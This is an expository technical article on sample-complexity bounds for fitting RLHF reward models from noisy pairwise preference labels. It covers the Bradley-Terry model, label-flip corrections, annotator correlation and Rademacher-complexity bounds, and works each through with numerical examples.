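# Sample-complexity bounds for learning reward models from noisy pairwise preferences

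## Preference data and what a sample-complexity bound claims

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for better responses. Developers of language models fit this function to comparisons in which a person, or another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward used in that training is therefore estimated from a finite set of noisy judgements. A sample-complexity bound is a theorem about how many judgements are enough for the fitted function to reach a stated accuracy. The definition of accuracy varies considerably between theorems, and most misreadings of them come from this difference.

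Statistical models of pairwise comparisons are much older than their use in reward learning. In 1927 the psychometrician L. L. Thurstone proposed a method for placing stimuli on a scale using only judgements of which of two is greater. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought comparisons into deep reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People without special expertise compared short segments of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learned Atari games and simulated robot locomotion without access to the reward function, with feedback on about 0.1% of its interactions. Analyses aimed at language models followed in 2023, including *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*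 by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao. It generalised a 2015 bound by Shah and colleagues from a fixed list of items, each with its own score, to rewards that are linear in features of the prompt and response.

### From comparisons to a fitted reward

A preference dataset is a list of n records. Each record holds a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a binary label for the winner, but no score for either response and no measure of how much better the winner was. The labels may come from annotators, domain experts, AI systems or automatic checkers. Pairwise labels are attractive because a rater who cannot tell whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 can often say confidently which of two responses is better (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). The choice of pairs also matters. If every losing response is obviously bad, a reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusal and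 little about subtle truthfulness. If the two responses are too similar, the labels become noisy and expensive.

Learning from these labels requires an assumption about how they arise. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual one. It posits a reward r* such that a labeller who sees y₁ and y₂ prefers y₁ with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(Δ*), where Δ* = r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂) and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

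In most theorems, r* is called the "true reward". "Label-generating reward" is a safer name, because r* is whatever reward accounts for the labels, and the designers may have intended a different one. A difference of 0 in r* between two responses makes the label a coin flip. A difference of 1 gives the response with the higher r* a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Under this model, two labellers can therefore disagree about a pair without either having misread it.

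To fit a reward model r̂, one searches a class of candidate functions for the one with the smallest average logistic loss. On a single comparison the loss is

−log σ(Δ̂), where Δ̂ = r̂(x, preferred response) − r̂(x, rejected response).

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's label, so minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation. The loss is log 2, about 0.693, for a model that scores the two items equally (Δ̂ = 0). It is 0.127 for a model that favours the winner by 2, and 2.127 for one that favours the loser by 2. The slope of the loss has size σ(−Δ̂), which is 0.12 when the model favours the winner by 2 and 0.88 when it favours the loser by 2. Gradient descent therefore responds mostly to comparisons where the current model favours the loser or scores the two items nearly equally.

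Only differences enter the loss, and this limits what any amount of data can teach. Take a reward r and add to it an arbitrary function c of the prompt alone, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x)

= r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂),

and σ turns equal differences into equal probabilities. The rewards r and r′ predict the same labels for every pair, so comparisons cannot tell them apart. A score of 0.8 on one prompt and 0.3 on another is no evidence that the first response is better in any absolute sense. Zhu and colleagues give a small instance in which the two available responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference of the features is (0, 1), so the weight on the first feature never affects a label and the data leave it undetermined.

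Under the Bradley–Terry model, preference labels identify the scale of the reward. If the labeller prefers y₁ with probability p, the reward difference is Δ* = log(p/(1 − p)), so the frequency of wins determines its size. For example, doubling every reward turns a 73% preference into an 88% one, which enough labels would reveal. This inference depends on the logistic form of σ. If labellers' choices do not follow that form, the fitted differences can still be computed, but they cannot be interpreted as log-odds of preference.

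### A running example

Suppose a developer has n = 50,000 independent comparisons and fits a linear reward, r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y), where φ is a fixed map from a prompt x and response y to a vector of d features, and w is the vector of weights to learn. Both vectors have Euclidean norm at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every reward then lies in [−1, 1] and every reward difference in [−2, 2], so every preference probability under the model lies between 0.119 and 0.881. This example leaves d unspecified for now because only some bounds depend on it.

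Zhu and colleagues analyse this class with general limits on the two norms. They note that in a language model, φ usually comes from removing the last layer of the pretrained network. They acknowledge that keeping φ fixed is a simplification, because reward learning in InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training procedure they use as a template, can adjust the features as well as the final weights.

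Fixed features do occur in practice, at least in research. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) fitted linear rewards on frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. The reported reward margins average between 8.8 and 11.3, far above the limit of 2 in the running example. That limit keeps the arithmetic simple, but it makes bounds that worsen as the range of rewards grows look better than they would with a larger limit. Some limit is still necessary. If a weight vector ranks every training pair correctly, scaling it up always lowers the logistic loss, so no minimiser exists without a cap on the norm.

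The other convenient assumption is that the pairs are independent. Developers often ask a labeller to rank several responses to a prompt, then split the ranking into pairs. A ranking of seven responses yields 21 pairs, so 50,000 pairs collected this way would come from fewer than 2,400 independent rankings.

### Risk, excess risk and sample size

The empirical risk of a reward model is its average loss on the n comparisons in the dataset. Its population risk is its expected loss on a new comparison drawn with the same prompt distribution, method of producing responses and kind of labeller. For a reward model fixed before the data was collected, the empirical risk equals the population risk on average. For r̂ it tends to be too low, because the fitting procedure chose r̂ for its low loss on these comparisons.

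The population risk cannot reach zero because the labels are random. On pairs with Δ* = 1, a reward model with exactly the right difference has an expected loss of 0.582, and a model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.693, which is only 0.111 higher. Theorists therefore often work with the excess risk, which is the population risk of r̂ minus that of the best model in the class.

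Pukdee and colleagues show that, for the logistic loss, the population risk equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's preference probabilities to the actual ones. KL divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they agree. If r* belongs to the class, the excess risk equals this average divergence. For the pairs with Δ* = 1 and a constant reward, it is the 0.111 just computed.

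For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, a sample-complexity bound gives a number N(ε, δ) such that, once n exceeds it, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Learning theorists call this a "probably approximately correct", or PAC, guarantee. In the textbook version, the labels contain no noise and the error is the share of inputs the fitted model gets wrong. Preference labels need the agnostic version, which instead measures the fitted model's excess error over the best model in the class.

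The probability 1 − δ is over the random draw of the dataset. If δ = 0.05 and many developers each collected a dataset of the same size in the same way, we would expect at least 95% of them to get a reward model whose error is within the tolerance. A particular developer cannot tell from the theorem whether their own model is within it. The value of δ is also unrelated to the chance that the model misjudges a given pair.

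The simplest bound of this kind, which Zhao proves in a few lines, covers a finite class of M candidate models and counts errors as mispredicted labels. For one candidate fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the error rate on the sample differs from the population error rate by more than ε to 2e^(−2nε²). Adding up this chance over all M candidates and requiring the total to be at most δ gives

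N(ε, δ) = (log(2M) + log(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

With a million candidate reward models, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 87,500 comparisons. With 50,000 comparisons the tolerance is 0.013, so the error rate on the sample is within 1.3 percentage points of the population error rate for all million candidates at once, including whichever one the developer selects. Halving ε quadruples the number of comparisons required, but raising the confidence by lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 increases it by only 22%.

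A uniform guarantee of this sort also controls the excess risk. Write R̂ and R for empirical and population risk, let r̂ minimise R̂, and let r_b be the best model in the class under R. If R̂ and R differ by at most ε for every candidate, then

R(r̂) ≤ R̂(r̂) + ε ≤ R̂(r_b) + ε ≤ R(r_b) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because r̂ has the smallest empirical risk. The argument works for any loss, provided the risk in the guarantee is the one the developer minimises.

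However, counting candidates soon stops giving useful bounds as the class grows. Suppose the linear reward has d = 4,096 features and a computer stores each weight in 16 bits. The class then has at most 2^65,536 members, and the formula with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05 gives a tolerance of 0.67. That bound is vacuous, since guessing labels at random has an error rate of one half. The theorem is still correct, and the linear reward may well predict new labels accurately, but this calculation doesn't show that it will. A useful bound for the running example needs a measure of the class that accounts for the norms of w and φ.

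### Five claims that a bound might support

The ε in a theorem can stand for quite different kinds of error. A reader might take "the reward model is accurate to within ε" to mean any of the following.

1. The model predicts new labels: on fresh comparisons from the same source, its loss or its error rate is close to the best in the class.
2. The model estimates reward differences: Δ̂ is close to Δ*. Good label prediction alone does not give this, because σ is nearly flat at large differences, and differences of 5 and 8 correspond to preference probabilities of 99.3% and 99.97%, which few datasets could distinguish.
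3. The model orders responses correctly: Δ̂ and Δ* have the same sign. A small error in the estimated differences does not ensure it, because even a small error reverses the order of two responses whose rewards are closer together than that error.
4. A policy optimised against the model does well under r*. Correct ordering of typical pairs is not enough, since optimisation seeks out the responses with the highest r̂, and these may be ones that the comparisons hardly covered.
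5. The model matches the intended reward. Success under r* does not establish this, because r* is the reward behind the labels, and labellers may favour qualities, such as length or a confident tone, that the designers never meant to reward.

The claims do not form a sequence in which each one implies those before it. For example, a fitted reward equal to 2r* orders every pair correctly but doubles every reward difference. The order matters more for most uses, but the scale also matters when a policy trades reward against a penalty, such as distance from the model it started from.

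Zhu and colleagues prove that the gap exists for the fourth claim. They show that the maximum likelihood estimate of a linear reward converges to the reward that generated the labels at a rate of about √(d/n), with error measured on the kinds of feature differences that occur in the data. They then construct a problem with four possible responses in which the policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 in expectation, for every n greater than 1. Collecting more comparisons from the same sampling distribution therefore does not remove the loss. The example is a worst case and does not show how often real preference data have this defect. But it does show that a bound on estimation error over the compared pairs does not guarantee that the optimised policy is good without a further assumption about coverage.

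## Label noise and which errors average out

Raters misread responses, guess when two are close, and have tastes of their own. A larger dataset removes only some of the resulting error. Theorems on preference learning often assume that label noise is sub-Gaussian. Binary labels satisfy most of this condition automatically, but their noise may not have mean zero, and errors average out only if they meet that requirement.

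### The residual of a binary label

Let y be 1 if the labeller prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. The residual ξ = y − σ(Δ*) is the label minus its probability under the Bradley–Terry model. A mean-zero variable ξ is sub-Gaussian with parameter s if

E[e^(λξ)] ≤ e^(λ²s²/2) for every real λ.

A Gaussian variable with standard deviation s satisfies this with equality, so the condition means the tails of ξ are no heavier than that Gaussian's.

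Fix a pair and write p = σ(Δ*). The residual equals 1 − p with probability p, and −p with probability 1 − p. Its mean is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0, and its two values lie exactly 1 apart. The logarithm of its moment generating function is

ψ(λ) = log(1 − p + pe^λ) − λp.

Both ψ and its first derivative are zero at λ = 0. The second derivative is q(1 − q), where q = pe^λ/(1 − p + pe^λ) lies between 0 and 1, so it never exceeds 1/4. Integrating twice gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²/8, which satisfies the definition with s = 1/2. This is Hoeffding's lemma for a variable with two values. The bound holds for every p, so s is the same for a nearly certain label and a coin flip. With 50,000 independent labels, the average residual is within about 0.006 of zero with probability at least 95%.

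Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly assume in their proof that the label residuals are sub-Gaussian with some parameter R. Their algorithm learns from preferences between trajectories (sequences of states and actions). They note that R is at most 1, because the residual lies between −1 and 1. For any one pair, the residual takes only two values, 1 apart, so R = 1/2 is enough and would halve the main term in the width of their confidence region for the rewards.

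The zero mean depends on an assumption about how labellers choose. Novoseller and colleagues assume that the preference probability is linear in the reward difference. Suppose instead that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and an analyst uses the line 1/2 + Δ*/4, which has the same slope at zero. At Δ* = 1 the line is nearly right, giving 75% when the actual figure is 73%. At Δ* = 2 it gives 100%, but labellers choose the better response only 88% of the time. The average residual on those pairs is −0.12, however many labels are collected. The algorithm still performed well in some of Novoseller and colleagues' simulations where preferences came from a logistic model, so the mismatch need not do serious harm, but their proof does not cover it.

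The gradient of the logistic loss shows what a non-zero mean does to a fitted reward. For a linear reward, the gradient at the label-generating weights is the average over comparisons of

−(y − σ(Δ*)) · (φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)).

If the residual has mean zero for every pair, this average tends to zero as n grows, and the label-generating weights minimise the loss in the limit. If the residual instead has mean b, which can vary between pairs, the average tends to the mean of −b times the feature difference. More data makes the estimate of that mean more precise but does not shrink the mean itself. Errors that are correlated with some feature difference therefore do not average out, and the fitted weights are wrong even in the limit.

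### Noise in the hidden utility

"Noise" can also mean random error in how a labeller perceives the reward difference Δ*. Suppose the labeller perceives Δ* + e, where e is random, and prefers the first response when this sum is positive. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) treats the two classic models in this form. A Gaussian e gives Thurstone's model. If e follows a logistic distribution with scale ω, the preference probability is σ(Δ*/ω), which is the Bradley–Terry model when ω = 1.

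Logistic noise is not sub-Gaussian. For ω = 1, its tails shrink like e^(−t) and its moment generating function is infinite when |λ| ≥ 1, so no finite s satisfies the definition. A standard logistic variable is over 2,000 times as likely to exceed 10 as a Gaussian with the same variance. A theorem that required sub-Gaussian noise in the hidden utility would therefore exclude the Bradley–Terry model. Theorems about labels don't need that assumption, because a label records only the sign of Δ* + e. Large and small errors produce the same label if they give Δ* + e the same sign, and the label's residual is still sub-Gaussian with parameter 1/2.

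The amount of hidden noise still affects how much data is needed, because it changes the preference probabilities. Doubling the noise scale ω turns a 73% preference into a 62% one. Shah and colleagues prove a bound for maximum likelihood in which the squared error over the compared pairs is proportional to ω²d/n for d items and n comparisons, with a further factor that depends on the range of scores relative to ω. They assume ω is known. If it isn't, comparisons determine only the ratio r*/ω.

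*Linear Distance Metric Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) gives a similar result for learning a distance from noisy binary labels. When the loss function matches the noise distribution, the parameters can be recovered at any noise level with enough samples. In simulations with 15,000 training samples, test accuracy fell to 65% when logistic noise flipped about half the labels. With 45% of labels flipped, accuracy against the noise-free labels approached 100% as the sample grew.

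For numerical ratings, the sub-Gaussian parameter does matter. If a rater reports r* + e, where e has standard deviation s, the average of n ratings has standard error s/√n, so the number of ratings required grows as s². The rating scale puts only a loose limit on s. For ratings from 1 to 10, Hoeffding's lemma gives s ≤ 4.5, half the range. If the errors are roughly Gaussian with s = 1.5, using 4.5 in the bound gives nine times as many ratings as needed.

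Shah and colleagues find that the errors from comparisons and from ratings shrink at the same rate in n and d, apart from constants. The choice between the two formats therefore depends on how noisy each judgement is. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that ratings were often considerably noisier than comparisons in experiments on a variety of tasks. In some PAC-Bayes bounds, "sub-Gaussian" describes the loss, and in some analyses of policy optimisation it describes the reward model's error. Binary labels alone do not guarantee that either is sub-Gaussian.

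### Labels flipped at random

Suppose a labeller chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, and then something unrelated to the pair, such as a slip of the mouse, reverses the recorded label with probability η < 1/2. The first response wins the recorded label with probability

(1 − η)σ(Δ*) + η(1 − σ(Δ*)) = η + (1 − 2η)σ(Δ*).

This probability is above one half exactly when σ(Δ*) is, so the flips never change which response wins more often, but they do distort the scale. The residual relative to σ(Δ*) now has mean η(1 − 2σ(Δ*)), which is negative whenever the first response is better. A developer who ignores the flips and infers reward differences from the recorded win rates gets the following values.

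| Actual difference Δ* | Apparent difference, η = 0.10 | Apparent difference, η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| no limit | 2.20 | 1.10 |

Large reward differences shrink proportionally more than small ones, so multiplying the fitted reward by a constant does not undo the shrinkage. For the same reason, a reward that is linear in the features no longer fits the labels exactly.

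A developer who knows η can correct for it. One way is to maximise the likelihood with η + (1 − 2η)σ(Δ̂) as the predicted probability. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose another. Write ℓ(t) = −log σ(t), and let Δ̂ be the fitted difference in favour of the recorded winner. Their loss is

[(1 − η)ℓ(Δ̂) − ηℓ(−Δ̂)] / (1 − 2η).

Averaged over the random flip, the loss for the correct label has the coefficient (1 − η)² − η² = 1 − 2η, and the loss for the reversed label cancels. Dividing by 1 − 2η leaves the loss on the clean label. Since ℓ(−t) = ℓ(t) + t, the corrected loss also equals ℓ(Δ̂) − ηΔ̂/(1 − 2η). The second term undoes the shrinkage by lowering the loss for larger differences, but it falls without limit as Δ̂ grows, so the cap on the norm of the weights is essential.

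Chowdhury and colleagues developed this loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They note that the loss also works for reward models. Their error bound is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2η). In experiments with added flips, the corrected method outperformed ordinary DPO and a common alternative based on label smoothing. Their theory assumes η is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

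Flips also lower the accuracy that a developer measures on held-out comparisons. Let e be a model's error rate on clean labels, meaning the labels before any flip. The model disagrees with a recorded label if it was wrong and no flip occurred, or if it was right and a flip did occur:

measured error = (1 − η)e + η(1 − e) = η + (1 − 2η)e.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) attributes this identity to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, who introduced the random-flip model in 1988. With η = 0.25, a measured accuracy of 70% is a measured error of 0.30. Solving for e gives 0.10, or 90% accuracy on clean labels. The measured error rises with e, so the model with the lowest expected error on flipped labels also has the lowest on clean ones.

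The correction is sensitive to η. If the flip rate were 0.20, the same 70% measured accuracy would correspond to only 83% on clean labels. Clean preference labels are also random. In the running example, no model can predict more than 88.1% of them, so with a quarter of labels flipped, measured accuracy cannot exceed 69% except by luck in the test sample. A reliable measurement of 70% would therefore mean that the assumed flip rate is too high or the assumed limit on rewards is too low.

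Estimating η from the comparisons themselves is difficult for the same reason. Diochnos describes a method that assumes some model in the class makes no errors on clean labels. The lowest achievable measured error then equals η, and the method tries upper limits of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on until the data support one. Preference data violate this assumption. On pairs with Δ* = 1, the best model disagrees with 27% of the labels even when none are flipped, and the method would count these disagreements as flips. Including pairs with an undisputed answer gives a more direct estimate, but raters may make fewer mistakes on easy pairs than on hard ones.

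The accuracy identity also gives the cost of flips in data. If the clean error rates of two models differ by ε, their measured error rates differ by only (1 − 2η)ε. To choose between them reliably, a developer must estimate each measured rate to within half of that gap. Putting (1 − 2η)ε/2 in place of the tolerance in the earlier bound for M candidate models gives

n ≥ 2 log(2M/δ) / ((1 − 2η)²ε²).

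A flip rate of η therefore multiplies the required number of labels by 1/(1 − 2η)². The factor is 1.6 at 10%, 4 at 25% and 25 at 40%. The 87,500 clean labels calculated earlier for a million candidates become 350,000 if a quarter of the labels are flipped. Under this bound, 50,000 labels with a quarter flipped give the same guarantee as 12,500 clean ones.

Asking several people about each pair does not avoid the need for extra labels. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares two simple strategies, one label per item from a random annotator and a majority vote on every item. In both, the total number of labels grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is now the average flip rate of the annotators. For preferences, a majority vote also distorts the scale. If each vote has a 73% chance of favoring the better option, the majority of three votes favors it 82% of the time,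 as if Δ* were 1.5 instead of 1. Keeping the three votes as separate labels avoids this distortion.

### Errors that depend on the response or the annotator

Real flip rates vary from pair to pair. If the rate stays below one half on every pair and a flip is equally likely in both directions, most recorded labels still favor the better response. Learning theorists call this condition Massart noise. But the accuracy correction no longer works with a single η, and the fitted differences shrink by different amounts on different pairs.

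A bias toward longer responses is worse than random label flips because it always favours the same side. Suppose labellers pick the longer response a quarter of the time regardless of content, and otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model. A shorter response that is better by Δ* then wins with probability 0.75σ(Δ*). This is below one half when Δ* is less than log 2, about 0.69, so all such pairs end up in the wrong order. If the clean labels favour the shorter response half the time, the bias changes 12.5% of labels. Random flips at a rate of 25% change twice as many labels but don't reverse the order of any pair.

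Diochnos shows that choosing the model that disagrees with the fewest labels needs no more data under malicious label noise than under random flips. In the malicious case, an adversary gets the chance to flip each label with probability η < 1/2 and decides whether to do so. This result is consistent with the example here because it assumes that clean labels are never ambiguous, so the right answer starts with 100% of the labels and keeps at least 1 − η of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better response may start with 60% of the labels and lose its majority.

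If the features encode length, the residual in this example is correlated with one of them, so the fitted reward gives length too much weight. A larger dataset makes the estimate of that weight more precise but does not correct it. If labellers instead added some value for length to every judgement, their labels would fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the error would be in r* itself.

Other errors do average out, but more slowly than the number of labels suggests. Suppose each annotator supplies m labels, and the residuals of any two labels from the same annotator have correlation ρ. If one residual has variance v, the average of the m residuals has variance

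(v/m) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Survey statisticians call the second factor the design effect. If 100 annotators each supply 500 of the 50,000 labels and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 10.98, so the dataset carries as much information as about 4,600 independent labels.

Mild differences between annotators are enough to produce a correlation of 0.02. Suppose annotators differ in how often they choose the longer of two equally good responses, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. The covariance between two labels from one annotator is then about 0.005, and the variance of a single label is about 0.25, so ρ is about 0.02.

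Collecting more labels from the same people hardly helps. With ρ = 0.02, labels from 100 annotators are worth at most 100/0.02 = 5,000 independent labels, however many each person supplies. The same 50,000 labels would be worth about 25,000 independent ones if 1,000 annotators supplied 50 each. These figures are approximate, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes independence and does not hold when n is replaced by an effective sample size. The correlation also differs between features. Personal tastes for length mainly affect the weight on length and may barely reduce the precision of other weights. The calculation also assumes that personal tastes cancel out across annotators. If most people prefer longer responses, hiring more annotators does not remove that bias.

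### Noisy feedback in language-model training

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study noise in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, including DPO (logistic loss), IPO (squared loss) and SLiC (hinge loss). Their first noise model flips each label with probability η. Their second draws the label with probability σ(Δ*/ω), which amounts to logistic noise in the hidden utility. They measure error as the share of new samples on which the trained model disagrees with the clean preference.

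Their main theorem concerns a simplified model in which training changes only the last layer and stops after a limited number of gradient steps. The same two responses are available for every prompt, and which one is better depends on the prompt. The embeddings of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere, one for each preference. Let k be the concentration of the clusters relative to the embedding dimension d, and let 2φ be the angle between their mean directions. For N training samples, the theorem bounds the error by a constant times exp(−dk²/(5(2 + k))), with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²), provided that the flip rate is at most

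1/2 − C · ((2 + k)/k) · √(log N / N),

where C depends on the angle, the concentration and the length of training. Tight, well-separated clusters thus keep the error close to zero until the flip rate comes near one half. For loose clusters, the number of samples needed to tolerate a flip rate η grows as 1/(k²(1 − 2η)²), up to logarithmic factors. This is the factor derived above for a finite class, with an added penalty for loose clusters.

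Reversing every label reverses every prediction of the trained model, so for any concentration, angle and number of samples, the expected error at flip rate η equals one minus the expected error at 1 − η. The expected error is therefore exactly one half at η = 0.5, and the error curve is nearly straight close to that point.

The conditions of the main theorem are far stricter than its summary suggests. One requires cos φ to be less than k/(5(k + 2)), which is below 1/5 for every k. The two mean directions must then be at least about 157° apart, and tan φ must exceed √24. Another condition requires tan φ to be at most √(log N). Both can hold only if log N is greater than 24, which means more than 26 billion samples.

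Im and Li's experiments fall far outside this range, so they provide separate evidence rather than a test of the bound. In simulations with 512-dimensional embeddings, they varied the flip rate from 0 to 0.5, the concentration from 1/8 to 2, and the number of samples from 200 to 2,000, with 100 runs per setting. As the flip rate rose, accuracy fell more slowly when the clusters were tighter or the sample was larger.

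They then fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's evaluation datasets, each testing for one behaviour. They avoided Anthropic's better-known helpful-harmless data because earlier work had estimated that 25–30% of it is already noise. The embeddings of the two classes were 5.1 apart on average for "desire to remove safety precautions" and 18.3 apart for "willingness to make acausal trades". With all three losses, accuracy held up at higher flip rates on the second behaviour than on the first. Across three Llama models, robustness increased with the separation between classes.

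To reach an average flip rate of 25% through hidden noise, Im and Li needed ω = 4.8 for the first behaviour and 26 for the second. The same amount of hidden noise therefore changes far fewer labels when the reward differences are large. But the second dataset is not well separated by the theorem's standard. The embeddings have an average norm of about 140. If the distances are in the same units, the mean directions for that behaviour are only about 8° apart. The theorem does not explain the robustness that Im and Li observed.

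Im and Li expect the theorem to extend to flip rates that differ between samples, with the average rate replacing η. Their proof relies on flips being independent of the embeddings. In expectation, such flips shorten a cluster's average without changing its direction. Flips that depend on content, such as those caused by a preference for longer responses, can also change the direction. When they do, the average flip rate is a poor measure of the damage.

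## Rademacher bounds on predicting new preferences

Counting candidate models gave a vacuous bound for a linear reward with 4,096 features, because the count grows with every extra weight. Rademacher complexity measures a class of functions by how well its members can match random signs. For a linear reward, it depends on the norms of the weights and features, not on the number of features, so it gives a meaningful bound for the running example. The bound applies only to predicting new labels from the same source.

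### Matching random signs

Take a sample z₁, …, zₙ and a class F of functions. Draw signs τ₁, …, τₙ independently, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. The empirical Rademacher complexity of F on this sample is

Rad(F) = E[ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ τᵢ f(zᵢ) ],

where the expectation is over the signs and "sup" means the largest value that any function in the class can reach. The signs contain no information, so a class that matches them well could also match the noise in a set of labels. A class with only one function has complexity 0. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample has complexity 1.

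For preference data, the relevant functions are reward differences. In the running example the difference on comparison i is w·vᵢ, where vᵢ = φ(xᵢ, y₁) − φ(xᵢ, y₂). The weight vector that best matches the signs points in the direction of Σ τᵢvᵢ, so

Rad = (1/n) E‖Σ τᵢvᵢ‖ ≤ (1/n) √(Σ‖vᵢ‖²) ≤ 2/√n.

The first inequality holds because the products τᵢτⱼ average to zero for different i and j. The second holds because two feature vectors of norm at most 1 are at most 2 apart. With 50,000 comparisons, the complexity is at most 0.0089 for any d. The complexity also does not depend on the labels, because swapping the winner and the loser only reverses the sign of vᵢ, and τᵢ is equally likely to be positive or negative. A developer can therefore compute the complexity before anyone has labelled a pair.

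For any class of rewards, linear or not, the class of differences has at most twice the complexity of the class itself. The sum splits into one part for the first responses and one for the second, and the best match to the whole is at most the sum of the best matches to the two parts. The factor of two is often loose. If the features have norm 1 and the two responses to each prompt have a cosine similarity of 0.8, every vᵢ has length 0.63, and the complexity is at most 0.63/√n.

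### From complexity to excess risk

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the standard argument to prove an estimation bound for reward models with bounded rewards. As with a finite class, the excess risk is at most twice the largest gap, over all models in the class, between the empirical risk R̂ and the population risk R. If training stops short of the minimum, the excess training loss adds to the bound, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes.

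Symmetrisation limits the average size of the largest gap. Imagine a second dataset of n comparisons from the same source, with empirical risk R̂′. The population risk R is the average of R̂′ over such datasets, so

E[sup (R − R̂)] ≤ E[sup (R̂′ − R̂)] = E[sup (1/n) Σ τᵢ(ℓ′ᵢ − ℓᵢ)] ≤ 2 E[Rad(losses)],

where ℓᵢ and ℓ′ᵢ are the losses on the i-th comparison of each dataset. The signs can enter in the middle because exchanging the i-th records of the two datasets leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The last step separates the two datasets, and each contributes one Rademacher complexity. The same argument bounds gaps in the other direction.

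The remaining term is the complexity of the losses, which the contraction lemma bounds by the complexity of the reward differences. The proof fixes every sign except τᵢ and averages over its two values, which compares two models through the difference between their losses on comparison i. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size, so the two losses differ by at most as much as the two models' values of Δ̂. Repeating this argument for each comparison proves the lemma. The complexity of the reward differences is at most 2/√n here, so the complexity of the losses is also at most 2/√n.

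Finally, the largest gap in one dataset may exceed its average. No loss in the running example is greater than L = 2.127, so changing one record moves the largest gap by at most L/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of independent data, then gives an extra term of L√(log(2/δ)/(2n)). With probability at least 1 − δ,

excess risk ≤ 2 · [ 4/√n + L√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) ].

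### The bound at 50,000 comparisons

For δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 13.8/√n. At n = 50,000, it is 0.062 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). Reducing it to 0.01 nats requires n to be about 1.9 million.

A more careful argument halves this number. The best model in the class, r_b, does not depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality alone covers its gap, and the Rademacher complexity enters the bound only once. The bound becomes 0.044 nats at 50,000 comparisons, and lowering it to 0.01 nats requires about 960,000. Both figures are upper limits from a proof, not estimates of how much data the developer needs.

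The bound of 0.062 is better compared with the excess risk of guessing (a constant reward) than with its total loss of log 2, about 0.69, because even the best model has a substantial loss. If every pair has |Δ*| = 1, guessing has an excess risk of 0.111, so the bound guarantees that the fitted model does better. If every pair has |Δ*| = 0.5, the excess risk of guessing is only 0.030, and the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement. When |Δ*| is the same for every pair, it must be at least about 0.73 for the bound to guarantee that the fitted model beats guessing.

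Larger rewards make the signal stronger but worsen the bound. If reward differences can be as large as D, both the complexity and the range of the loss grow roughly in proportion to D. The linear rewards that Pukdee and colleagues fitted to real data had average margins of around 10, so a cap of 20 would be more realistic than 2. That cap gives a bound of 0.60 nats at 50,000 comparisons and raises the number of comparisons needed for a bound of 0.01 nats to about 180 million.

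The same method can bound the share of mispredicted labels. That error jumps from 0 to 1 when Δ̂ changes sign, so the contraction lemma does not apply to it directly. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses a ramp loss instead. This loss is 1 when the model favours the loser, 0 when it favours the winner by at least a margin m, and changes linearly in between. Its slope is 1/m. For linear rewards in the running example, the error rate on new labels is at most

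(share of training pairs where the winner leads by less than m) + 4/(m√n) + √(2 log(2/δ)/n).

With m = 0.5, the last two terms add up to 0.048. If the winner leads by at least 0.5 on 70% of the training pairs, then with 95% confidence the model mispredicts at most 35% of new labels.

Some developers enlarge a preference dataset with labels from the reward model itself, called pseudo-labels. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) bounds the risk of a reward model trained on both human labels and pseudo-labels, for comparisons between trajectories of simulated robots. The bound includes an extra term equal to the share of wrong pseudo-labels multiplied by the largest possible loss. In the running example, 5% wrong pseudo-labels would add 0.11 nats, more than the entire bound for 50,000 human labels. Adding more pseudo-labels with the same error rate does not reduce this term. LEASE therefore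 keeps only generated pairs on which several reward models are confident and agree closely.

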